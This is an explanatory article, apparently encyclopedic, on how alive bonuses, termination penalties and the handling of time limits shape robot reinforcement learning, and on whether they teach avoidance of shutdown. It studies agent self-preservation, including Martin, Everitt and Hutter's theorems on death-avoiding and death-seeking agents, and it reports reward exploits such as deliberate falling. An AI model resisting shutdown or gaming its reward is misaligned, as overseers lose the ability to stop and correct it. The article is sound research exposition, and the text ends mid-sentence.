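# Alive bonuses and termination penalties in robot training, and whether they teach robots to avoid shutdown

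## How a robot is trained by reward and how its episodes end

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine by trial and error. An engineer writes a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's controller to increase the total reward. Roboticists use reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, to train robots to walk, run and handle objects. Reward rules for walking often include an alive bonus, a small constant reward for every time step on which the robot has not fallen.

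A walking robot trained in simulation may earn a point for every time step it stays upright. It stops earning points if it falls or if somebody switches it off, which raises the question of whether the training also teaches it to resist being switched off. The reward rule has no term for an off switch, but it does make the robot lose reward when a training attempt ends in certain ways. The size of that loss depends on which events end an attempt and on how the learning algorithm records them.

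### A simulated quadruped

The Farama Foundation's *Ant* is a standard practice problem for learning algorithms, and the foundation maintains it as part of Gymnasium, a widely used library of such problems. The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, 75 cm tall and a little over 900 grams in weight, with a motor at each of eight hinges. Twenty times per simulated second the controller receives 105 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, joint angles, velocities, contact forces) and returns eight, one torque per hinge. The trained function that turns the readings into torques is the policy. Each step brings this reward:

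reward = 1 if healthy + forward speed − cost of large torques − cost of hard contacts

"Healthy" mainly means that the torso's centre is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres off the ground. The alive bonus is 1 per step, so before deductions, an Ant that stands still with slack motors scores about 1, and one that trots at a metre per second scores about 2.

One training attempt is an episode. The robot starts near a standing pose, acts until something ends the attempt, and goes back to the start. The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

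G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step. Under that assumption, an episode with γ = 0.99 lasts about 100 steps on average, or five seconds for the Ant. So even if the robot never falls, only rewards within the next several seconds carry much weight.

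The value of a state is the return expected from that state onward. An Ant in mid-stride is in a state of higher value than an Ant tipping onto its back. During training, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate values, and the algorithm makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate. Waiting for complete returns is slow, so the critic is usually trained by bootstrapping. Its training target is the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, which replaces the rewards not yet seen.

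Training at scale makes this shortcut hard to avoid. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for ANYmal, a real quadruped, by simulating 4,096 copies of it in parallel. Each copy took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, between policy updates. The run of 1,500 updates took under twenty minutes on a single graphics card and produced roughly 34 days of simulated experience. An episode could last 20 seconds, or about forty updates, so at most updates the algorithm had to rely on the critic's estimate for the rest of the episode. The project's code grew into a library that Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) describe in *RSL-RL*. The library works with several of the main robot simulators, and its main algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has become a standard in robot learning.

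### Four endings and two targets

The check for an ending is a routine part of every simulated step. In the toolkit that Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) present in *mjlab*, the policy acts, the physics advances, the software tests a set of stop conditions, the reward comes in, and any robot that met a stop condition goes back to the start. Across robot training generally, four kinds of event can stop an episode:

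- Failure. The Ant's torso leaves its permitted range of heights, or a walking robot tips too far. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, part of a toolkit from NVIDIA, has ready-made tests for a bad orientation, a low base, joints past their limits and contact forces where there should be none.
- Success. The robot reaches its goal and the task is over.
- A time limit. The Ant's episodes stop after 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.
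- A human stop. Somebody watching the robot presses an emergency stop or takes over the controls.

In all four cases the rewards stop arriving. The physics does not settle what that is worth, because the algorithm still needs a target for the critic at the last step, and there are two ways to compute one:

termination: target = r

truncation: target = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward on the last step, s′ is the state in which the episode stopped, and V(s′) is the critic's estimate of that state's value. After a termination, all later reward counts as zero. In the theory, the robot has entered an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. After a truncation, the learner uses V(s′) as an estimate of the rewards the robot would have received if it had continued.

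The target for the last step can differ greatly depending on whether the software records a termination or a truncation. An Ant that earns a net reward of 1 per step and would stay up indefinitely has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at γ = 0.99. If the episode stops and the software records a termination, the target for the last step is 1. If it records a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which the critic already predicted, so nothing changes. Repeated terminations lower the estimated value of the states that lead to them, and the policy shifts towards actions that avoid those states. Repeated truncations don't have this effect, provided the critic's estimates are about right.

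An engineer decides whether an ending counts as a failure or a truncation, often in a single line of code. In mjlab, according to the toolkit's documentation page *Terminations*, each stop condition is a named entry in a list, and adding time_out=True to an entry changes it from a failure to a truncation. The setting works on any condition in the list, not just time limits. Conventions for using it follow the engineer's idea of the task. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classifies a fall as termination and wandering out of bounds as truncation, although both result from the robot's own movements.

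A time limit can also be treated as either a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line out of control, because a crash after the finish doesn't count toward its total reward. If the finish is a truncation, the best policy drives as though the race continued, so it is slower over the counted laps but safer at the end. A human stop can be treated either way too. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), an emergency stop ends the attempt with a reward of −1. The target would be −1 if the stop were treated as a termination and −1 + γV(s′) if it were treated as a truncation.

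### Time limits and the origin of the distinction

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues for treating these endings differently. Researchers often cut episodes short because frequent restarts give the learner more varied experience. A common mistake was to let the algorithm treat the cut as the end of the task.

Their clearest demonstration uses a small grid with two goals. Reaching the one in the top-right corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the one in the bottom-left gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. Episodes start from a random cell and stop after three steps. The learner stores an estimated value for every action in every cell, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and does not observe how many steps remain.

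In one version the three-step cut counts as a termination. A cell beside the large goal is then worth 49. Further out, the cut falls on about one move in three, and on those moves the learner records the cost of moving and nothing afterwards:

v = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 × value of best neighbour) + ⅓(−1)

This gives values of roughly 49, 31, 20, 12 and 7 for cells one to five moves from the large goal. A cell beside the small goal is worth 19, so the small goal is a much better choice for a robot one move from it and five from the large one. The policy this training produced always headed for the closest goal, even from cells more than three steps away from it.

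In the other version, the learner bootstraps when the step limit cuts an episode off. The formula loses its last term and becomes v = −1 + 0.99 × value of best neighbour, and the values outward from the large goal are now about 49, 47.5, 46, 44.6 and 43. They fall only slightly with distance, so the policy heads for the large goal from everywhere. The researchers changed only how the learner values the last step, and kept the same grid, rewards and three-step limit.

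Bootstrapping at a time limit is correct only if the limit is part of the training schedule and not part of the task. Pardo and colleagues also trained a learner that could observe the time remaining, and they treated the limit as a termination. The learner went to the nearest goal when there was time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best strategy if the task really does last three steps.

The effect seen in the grid also appears in simulated robots such as Hopper, a one-legged machine rewarded for moving forward and for staying upright. With a visible clock and termination at 300 steps, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, a "photo finish" that would end in a fall if the simulation continued. With no clock and no discounting, training was unstable, and one result was a Hopper that stayed in place and collected its alive bonus. With bootstrapping at the time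 limit, Hopper learned from episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

The Hopper in the photo finish did not learn to avoid the end of its episodes, even though each one ended in a termination after which everything counted as zero. It could not have learned this, since the deadline came at step 300 whatever it did. This bears on the question about off switches, because a policy learns to avoid a termination only if its actions change whether or when the termination comes.

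Later work on legged robots found practical gains from bootstrapping at time limits. Rudin and colleagues gave their simulated ANYmals no clock, so the critic could not predict a time-out. Bootstrapping at time-outs raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%, though the robots could learn to walk without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in simulated walking, reports significant improvements from the same change, especially for the Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, which both reach the time limit more easily than other simulated robots.

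Software libraries adopted this distinction later. Gym, the OpenAI library from which Gymnasium descends, returned a single signal, "done", when an episode ended for any reason. Users could check the cause separately, but many did not. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. From version 0.26 the library returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The maintainers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because its authors would then have had no prompt to fix it.

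*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice to switch off bootstrapping at true terminal states and allow it at time limits. The PPO code in RSL-RL also handles time-outs correctly. A robot trained with such tools has therefore had many episodes end at a time limit without learning that running out of time is bad.

### The end of an episode and the off switch

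When a training episode ends, the simulator puts the robot back at the start and the policy continues from there, so nothing shuts down. A simulated ANYmal went through this at least once every 20 seconds. A termination changes a number in the critic's targets, which in turn changes the policy over many updates.

Switching off a robot in use is different from ending a training episode. Rudin and colleagues stopped changing the policy before they ran it on the physical ANYmal, where it only turned sensor readings into target joint positions. If somebody had cut the power, no algorithm would have computed a learning target for that last step, and the policy would not have changed. A shutdown of this kind cannot teach the robot anything. Whatever the robot does as a hand approaches the switch must come from the mapping from readings to movements that it learned in earlier training. For the Ant,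 that mapping takes in 105 numbers about its own body and the forces on it, none of which represents a person or a switch.

This separation holds only as long as nobody trains on what happens after deployment, and some teams do. Pronovost and colleagues treat a supervisor's stops as training data, so a person who stops the robot helps shape the next version of its policy. The training data then includes the stop as the end of an episode, and somebody has to choose a target for it.

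## What a bonus for staying alive and a penalty for ending do to the best policy

An alive bonus increases the reward a robot loses when an episode terminates, and a termination penalty adds to that loss. The return formula shows how much each one adds, and that, with discounting, a bonus on every step and a penalty at the end create the same incentive.

### A constant bonus and its equivalent penalty

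Suppose an engineer adds a bonus b to each step of an episode that terminates after T steps. The bonuses add this much to the return:

b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1)·b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus adds a total of 9.6 over 10 steps, 63 over 100 steps, and almost 100, its upper limit, over 1,000 steps. The episode length T is the only quantity in the formula that a policy can influence. A simulated arm that always runs for exactly 200 steps gains 86.6 whatever it does, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. A walking robot can fall, so the bonus favours policies under which it falls later or not at all.

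Here T counts steps up to a termination. A time limit recorded as a truncation costs the robot none of these bonuses.

The formula splits into two parts:

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^(T−1) × γb/(1 − γ)

The term b/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The other term, which is subtracted, is γb/(1 − γ) multiplied by γ^(T−1), the discount on the last step. A bonus of b on every step therefore gives the same ranking of policies as a single penalty of γb/(1 − γ) on the last step. For b = 1 and γ = 0.99, that penalty is 99.

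The conversion depends heavily on the discount factor. The same bonus of 1 equals a penalty of 9 at γ = 0.9 and of 999 at γ = 0.999. It also depends slightly on whether the last step earns the bonus. If it doesn't, the equivalent penalty is b/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for training with recovery interventions, uses both conventions in its experiments. The Ant collects its bonus of 1 even on the step that ends the episode, while a simulated Go1 quadruped gets nothing on that step.

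With discounting, a termination penalty rewards delaying a fall, just as an alive bonus does. If a robot cannot avoid a fall but can put it off by ten steps, lasting 11 steps instead of 1 raises its return under the bonus from 1 to 10.47. Under the penalty, the same delay reduces the discounted penalty from 99 to 89.53, so the gain is 9.47 either way. Without discounting (γ = 1), the two are no longer equivalent, because the penalty is the same whenever the robot falls, while the total bonus grows with every extra step.

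Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, in which a moving cart balances a pole, can use either a bonus or a penalty. By default every step pays +1, including the last. An optional setting restores an older reward of 0 per step and −1 on the step that ends the attempt. At γ = 0.99 the default return equals 100 plus 99 times the older one, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in Cart Pole because the reward has no other terms. It does matter in a walking task, where the reward also depends on speed and energy use, and a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a bonus of only about 0.01 per step.

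The Ant's reward illustrates that competition. In a simplified case without the deductions, the Ant can either trot at 1 metre per second without ever falling, or run at 3 metres per second with a chance p of falling on each step. With a bonus of 1, trotting gives a reward of 2 per step and has a value of 200. Running gives 4 per step and has a value of 4/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)). Running is better if p is below about 1%, or one fall every five seconds on average. Without the bonus, the limit is about 2%, or one fall every two and a half seconds. With a bonus of 10, it is 0.18%, or one fall every 27 seconds. A larger bonus makes the best policy more careful, but in this example no finite bonus reduces the limit to zero.

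### Why negative rewards favour falling

The formula also holds when b is negative, and then longer episodes score lower. Suppose a robot's only reward is −0.2 per step for using energy. Walking forever scores −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20. Falling at once scores −0.2, for the single step it took, so the best policy is to fall immediately. A bonus of 0.5 per step raises the net reward to +0.3 per step, so walking forever scores +30 and falling at once scores +0.3.

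Any bonus above 0.2 would reverse the order, and so would any termination penalty above 19.8. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state that when a task gives the same reward on every step, the aim is to make the episode last if the reward is positive and to end it as soon as possible if the reward is negative.

Most reward rules mix positive and negative terms, and the balance can change along the way. Suppose the robot nets +0.3 per step on flat ground and −0.5 on a slope, and it stands at the foot of a slope n steps long with flat ground beyond. Climbing and then walking on scores

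−50(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 30 × 0.99ⁿ

and falling at once scores −0.5. Climbing is better for slopes of up to 47 steps. From 48 steps, or about two and a half seconds at the Ant's control rate, falling is better, because discounting has shrunk the reward on the far side too much. A bonus that is large enough for most of the terrain can still leave places where the best policy is to fall.

*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to encourage longer episodes and to keep the total reward positive. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) shows what can happen without such an offset. Its method adds an artificial fear signal to keep a learner away from dangerous states. In one version, the signal was a small negative reward on every step, which made ending the game the best choice, and episodes grew shorter.

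### False optima in a pendulum

The arithmetic compares finished policies, but a learning algorithm has to find them through many small adjustments and can get stuck before it reaches the best one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots how the cost of a movement depends on a controller's settings, to show where a search would settle. Its main example is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor's torque is θ times the pendulum's angle from vertical, so θ is the only setting and a single curve shows how the cost depends on it. The cost of each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque.

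The cost is lowest near θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes against any lean. The curve has another dip near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. A search that starts close to this dip may stay there. The researchers compare this to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground because its reward penalizes effort too heavily.

They then ended each episode as soon as the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115°) from upright. Ending episodes early can remove the false optimum, since the pendulum can no longer hang down. But when each step carried only a cost, a new dip appeared at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes in the direction of the lean and throws the pendulum over the limit, which stops the costs. Adding an alive bonus removed this dip too.

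In the pendulum task, the search can get stuck on throwing the pendulum over, but the best policy is to keep it balanced, which takes almost no torque and so incurs almost no penalty. The walking robot with an energy penalty of 0.2, by contrast, is penalized for every step it takes, and its best policy is to fall.

Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that earlier papers had not sufficiently stressed the danger of combining termination with negative rewards. As a default, they suggest replacing each cost x with a reward of e^(−x). This reward lies between 0 and 1, so no step scores below zero and nobody has to tune a bonus. For small x, it is roughly 1 − x, which is an alive bonus of 1 minus the old cost. In their pendulum tests, however, the search progressed more slowly with these rewards than with plain costs.

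The evidence for the trap at θ = 0.5 comes only from the pendulum. The study also tested a simulated humanoid, whose episodes ended when anything but its feet touched the ground. In those tests, ending episodes early made the landscape smoother, with fewer false optima, but the tests did not cover the trap.

### Potential-based shaping and the neutral ending payment

Engineers often want to add rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this with a method called potential-based shaping. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

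F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that progress brings a reward and going back costs about as much. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these extras over an episode of N steps. Every state in the middle contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

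The shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if Φ is zero in the state where the episode ends, because a policy can change that state but not the first one.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. Suppose an engineer assigns the first ending a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, the first ending now yields 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and the second yields 100 + 9.9 = 109.9, so the best policy under the shaped reward goes to the wrong ending. With both potentials set to zero, the rewards return to 0 and 100.

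By this standard, an alive bonus is neutral only if the ending step gives a particular reward, even though the bonus is the same in every state. Müller and Kudenko show that a constant reward c corresponds to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −100, and an ordinary step gives a reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. On the ending step, Φ(s′) has to be zero, so that step must give a reward of 0 + 100 = 100.

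The totals confirm this. An episode that ends on its first step earns a total of 100. One that ends on its fiftieth step earns 49 bonuses, worth 38.9 after discounting, and a final reward worth 61.1 after discounting, which also add up to 100. A real alive bonus gives 1 or nothing on the ending step, which is 99 or 100 less than the neutral reward. This shortfall is the equivalent penalty derived above.

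For the walking robot with an energy cost of 0.2 per step, the different rules compare as follows at γ = 0.99:

| Reward rule | Falling at once | Walking for ever | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost only | −0.2 | −20 | Falling, by 19.8 |
| Bonus of 0.5 on every step | +0.3 | +30 | Walking, by 29.7 |
| Penalty of 49.5 on the ending step | −49.7 | −20 | Walking, by 29.7 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per ordinary step, 50 on the ending step | +49.8 | +30 | Falling, by 19.8 |

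The last row meets the theorem's condition but is useless to the engineer, because the best policy is still to fall. An alive bonus keeps the robot upright because it violates that condition.

The neutral reward of 100 consists of 1 for the ending step and 99 for the bonuses that would have followed. If the software records the ending as a truncation, the learner automatically adds those 99, along with its estimate of future reward from speed, energy and the reward rule's other terms.

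Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, requires the potential to be zero when a step limit cuts an episode off. This is right for a learner that counts no reward after the cut, but a learner that bootstraps already uses V(s′) to estimate the later rewards, so the potential can keep its usual value.

A reward that doesn't change the best policy can still interfere with learning. Müller and Kudenko warn that a large reward on every ending step can draw early exploration towards endings, and a large penalty can drive it away from them, even when an ending is the goal. Early in training, a walking robot falls in nearly every episode. If it receives 100 for each fall and 1 for each ordinary step, and its critic's estimates start near zero, the critic needs many updates before its estimates reflect that the rewards of 1 also add up to 100.

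The reward on the last step matters most directly when the model can choose to stop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image model that inspects its own pictures, repairs them and decides when to stop. At first, stopping on a wrong picture carried a penalty of 0.5 and stopping on a correct one brought no bonus, so stopping could break even only if the picture was certain to be right. The second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one that was already correct, so stopping broke even at a 50% chance of being right. The model began stopping on pictures it could still have repaired, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 79. In 112 of its 116 final failures, it had declared the picture finished.

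### A humanoid trained with potential-based rewards

Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested this kind of shaping in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot with ten controlled leg joints. Their baseline rewarded the robot for running and turning at commanded speeds and penalised effort and jerky movement. They then added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. They trained one set of policies with these as direct rewards, R(s), on every step, and another with them as potential-based rewards, γR(s′) − R(s).

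All the policies, including those with only the baseline reward, learned to run about equally well within 1,000 updates. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher. It also varied less across ten training runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 for the baseline.

Potential-based rewards showed a larger advantage when the researchers changed the weight on one added reward at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. They were far less sensitive to their weights than direct rewards, which could dominate the robot's behavior when weighted heavily. For example, too much direct reward for an upright torso spoiled the running, because a running body has to lean and sway.

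The direct rewards in this experiment also gave the robot a reason to stay up, because they totaled up to 11 points per step and stopped when the episode terminated. Converting them to potentials removed most of that incentive. The same conversion would remove an alive bonus almost entirely, since a constant b becomes γb − b, a penalty of 1% of b at γ = 0.99.

Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem by using R(s′) − R(s) for the shaping, because discounting inside the potential made training unstable. The learning algorithm still discounted at 0.99. They acknowledge that the best policy is therefore no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Their shaping differs from the exact formula by (1 − γ)R(s′), or 1% of the direct reward on each step. With their weights for the potentials, that is at most 0.06 points per step for staying in a good posture.

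They also kept a termination penalty in the baseline reward, with a weight of −100, for when the robot tips too far, moves too fast or collides with itself. At γ = 0.99 this equals an alive bonus of about 1 per step. Matching the commanded motion perfectly gives a reward of 15 per step before deductions. A robot that runs that well would lose up to 1,485 points of future reward by falling, so most of its incentive to stay up comes from the task reward.

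Policies trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward. The researchers think this is most likely because the stance gives more sideways stability, which helps the robot avoid termination early in training. The gait persisted after the robot had learned to run, and it appeared to hurt in fast turns, where the baseline policy often fell and triggered termination.

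### Ideal agents and the value of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of the sign rule for AIμ, an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and already knows how its world works. AIμ is a variant of Hutter's AIXI, a mathematically defined learner that considers every computable world consistent with its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected return.

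Death in this theory means that the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the researchers interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance of dying. They prove that death has the same value as entering a state where the reward is always 0, which is how a learning algorithm treats a termination. The agent therefore acts as though death were worth zero, even without an explicit representation of death.

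Their theorems about behaviour follow directly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at least one available action has a value above zero, that action is better than certain death, which is worth zero, so the agent never takes an action that is sure to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, as they can be in a range from −1 to 0, surviving is always worth less than dying, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

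Such a shift matters here because it lowers the value of every option except death, which stays fixed at zero. For an agent that cannot die, it would make no difference, because it would lower the value of every option equally. A designer can give death a value other than zero by adding an explicit death state with its own reward. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the death state gives a reward of 0.5 on every step forever, the agent chooses death whenever its best alternative averages less than 0.5 per step. The neutral termination reward of 100 in robot training works the same way, since it equals a bonus of 1 on the ending step and on every step after it.

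The self-preservation theorem covers only certain and immediate death. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 0.5 per step for sure or take a gamble with a 40% chance of immediate death and otherwise a reward of 1 per step. The agent takes the gamble because its average reward is higher, at 0.6 per step.

The paper also considers AIXI itself, which has to learn how dangerous its world is. AIXI can only learn from moments it has survived, so the longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls towards zero, even if the course is dangerous. Only its own death could correct the estimate, and it cannot learn from that. Robot training differs because a simulated robot falls thousands of times, and the algorithm uses every fall to improve the critic's estimate of how much reward the robot loses when an episode terminates.

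Martin and colleagues caution that no computer can run the agents they describe and that real agents may behave differently, but they describe the reward range as a setting for such agents' self-preservation drive. They tentatively propose negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to, before it could improve itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

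## How walking and manipulating robots are paid in practice

An engineer can train a walking robot not to fall with a bonus for every time step it stays up, a penalty for falling, or task rewards so large that it loses a lot by falling. Designers of current robots mix these in very different proportions. Engineers who train robots to handle objects often reward ending the episode quickly instead, because a robot that has finished its task has nothing left to do.

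### Six current walking tasks

*HuMBLE* trains two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid and the smaller Unitree G1 humanoid to walk in a human style at whatever speed an operator commands. *RuN* (2025) is another method for natural walking, tested on the G1. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66 cm two-legged robot that Disney built for live shows. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 90 cm humanoid to cross beams and stepping stones and to vault over boxes.

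The other two tasks come from toolkits that many teams start from. Isaac Lab includes a walking task for the Unitree H1 humanoid, and modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces its reward settings. Unitree publishes its own training code for the G1, and the *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists the default weights.

| Walking task | Alive bonus per step | Termination penalty | Endings that count as failure |
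|---|---|---|---|
| *HuMBLE*, Atlas and G1 | 30 | None | Torso below 0.5 m, very hard contact, feet colliding, straying far from the recorded motion |
| Grandia and colleagues, Disney's robot | 20 | None | Head or torso on the ground, head hitting torso |
| *RuN*, G1 | 1 | 200 | Anything the software records as a termination |
| modulabs, Isaac Lab's H1 task | None | 200 | Anything the software records as a termination |
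| *Parameter Tuning Guide*, Unitree's G1 task | 0.15 | None | Falling |
| Chen and colleagues, 90 cm humanoid | None | None | Torso contact, violent acceleration, tilting past 63° |

Each team chooses its own scale, so these numbers are meaningful only relative to the other rewards in the same task. In *HuMBLE*, a robot that follows its speed and turning commands perfectly earns 10 per step, so the survival bonus of 30 makes up three quarters of what it loses by falling. The share is about the same for Disney's robot, whose positive rewards for copying an animation total at most 7 per step. Isaac Lab's H1 earns up to 2 per step for following commands, which adds up to 200 when discounted at γ = 0.99, and the termination penalty doubles what the robot loses by falling. In Unitree's G1 task, the alive bonus is a tenth of the 1.5 available for following commands.

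*RuN* uses both a bonus and a penalty. It gives the bonus on every step except one that terminates the episode, as does Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*. At γ = 0.99, this bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a termination penalty of 100. The explicit penalty brings the total to 300, equivalent to a bonus of 3 per step alone. The humanoid task in NVIDIA's older Isaac Gym also combines the two. Its code, reprinted in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), has a reward for staying alive and a setting named "death_cost".

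Chen and colleagues use neither an alive bonus nor a termination penalty, yet they describe the policy's two essential objectives as following the velocity command and avoiding termination. Their robot can receive a reward of up to 6.6 per step for moving as commanded and staying upright, and it receives none of this after an episode terminates.

Like the Ant, the robot in Unitree's G1 task cannot see a person walking up to it. Its policy receives no camera or lidar data, according to the *rl training guide*, by the same author as the list of weights.

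### Why designers add the bonus

Grandia and colleagues write that the survival reward gives the robot a simple objective and keeps it from seeking an early end to the episode at the start of training. Their reward terms show why it might seek one. Most of them measure how closely the robot copies an animator's motion. Some are positive but shrink quickly with error, so a torso 15 cm from its target gets about 1% of the credit for position. Others are penalties that grow with the square of the error, with a weight of 15 for the ten leg joints and 100 for the four neck joints.

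Suppose that, early in training, every joint is 0.15 radians (about 9°) from its target and the robot earns almost nothing from the positive terms. The joint costs on each step are then

15 × 10 × 0.15² + 100 × 4 × 0.15² ≈ 12.4

Without a bonus, the reward for this step would be negative, so the learning algorithm would favour whatever ended the episode soonest, such as letting the head hit the ground. With the bonus of 20, the reward is about +7.6. The bonus can offset the penalty for errors of up to 0.19 radians (11°) in every joint.

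After training, the joints of the standing policy were off by 0.035 radians on average, which would reduce the reward by less than 1 per step. By that stage the imitation rewards alone would be enough to make staying up better than falling, but the bonus still has its full weight of 20. It solves a problem at the start of training, then continues to increase the reward lost in a fall until training ends. The robots have appeared in several public shows, where they ran for about ten hours in total without falling.

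*HuMBLE* has a similar problem, because its imitation rewards can fall below zero without limit. Let d be the robot's error in some quantity, such as torso speed, relative to how much that quantity varies in the recorded motion. Each imitation term is then a weight multiplied by

5 × exp(−d/10) − d²

This term is 5 for a perfect match and turns negative once d passes 2. Atlas has six such terms, with weights that add up to 5.5. If all six had the same error, their total before deductions for effort and jerky movement would turn negative at about d = 2 without the survival bonus and at about d = 3 with it. So with the bonus, the robot can move more clumsily and still score higher in a longer episode.

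Some toolkits replace a step's total reward with zero when it is negative, so a robot can't gain by falling early. leggedgym-ex's *legged robot config* does this by default through an option called "only_positive_rewards", and its default termination penalty is zero. The drawback is that steps with totals of −1 and −50 both become zero, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about which was worse.

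An alive bonus can also reverse the incentive if the condition for giving it is wrong. *PhySA* (2026), a study of rewards for smoother humanoid motion, reused a rule from a standard simulated humanoid that gives the bonus only when the body is at least 1.1 m high. The study applied this rule to the G1, whose standing height is 0.793 m, so the robot never received the bonus and got −10 on every step even if it stood perfectly. Setting the threshold at about 77% of each robot's standing height lowered it to 0.61 m for the G1, which then received the bonus 94.1% of the time. The G1 did not show the smoother motion the study sought, either before or after the correction.

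### Choosing what counts as a failure

Chen and colleagues use six stop conditions and record three of them as truncations: reaching the time limit, leaving the patch of terrain, and moving a joint faster than 50 radians per second. They treat excessive joint speed as a numerical problem in the simulation, not as bad behaviour by the robot.

The other three conditions count as failures. An episode ends if the torso touches something with a force above 1 newton or if the body accelerates at more than 40 m/s². If the robot tilts more than 63° from upright, the episode has a 1% chance of ending on each step. The robot therefore has an average of about 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover its balance, and it can learn from the attempt.

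A random tenth of the simulated robots are exempt from the contact and acceleration rules for 200 steps at a time, so they can practice continuing after a knock. The critic receives a signal that marks the exempt robots, because they lose much less reward from a collision than an ordinary robot, which loses all its future reward.

Without a termination rule, a robot may find a way of moving that the rule would have excluded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the height limit that normally ends a simulated humanoid's episode. An algorithm that searches for many different gaits then found a way for the humanoid to travel without using its feet.

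### An experiment with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Daniele Reda, Tianxin Tao and Michiel van de Panne tested how the size of the alive bonus affects learning. They trained Walker2D, a simulated pair of legs that moves in a vertical plane, ten times with each of three bonuses: 0, 1 and 5 per time step. They then tested every policy without the bonus, so the scores reflected only forward movement and the penalties attached to it.

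The default alive bonus of 1 gave much better results than no bonus or a bonus of 5. With no bonus, the algorithm had trouble finding even a basic gait, and the walker fell forward. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never took a step.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose standing still earns the bonus b on every step, while walking earns b + v but carries a chance of falling. At γ = 0.99, the value the experiment used, walking scores higher than standing only if the walker stays up for more than

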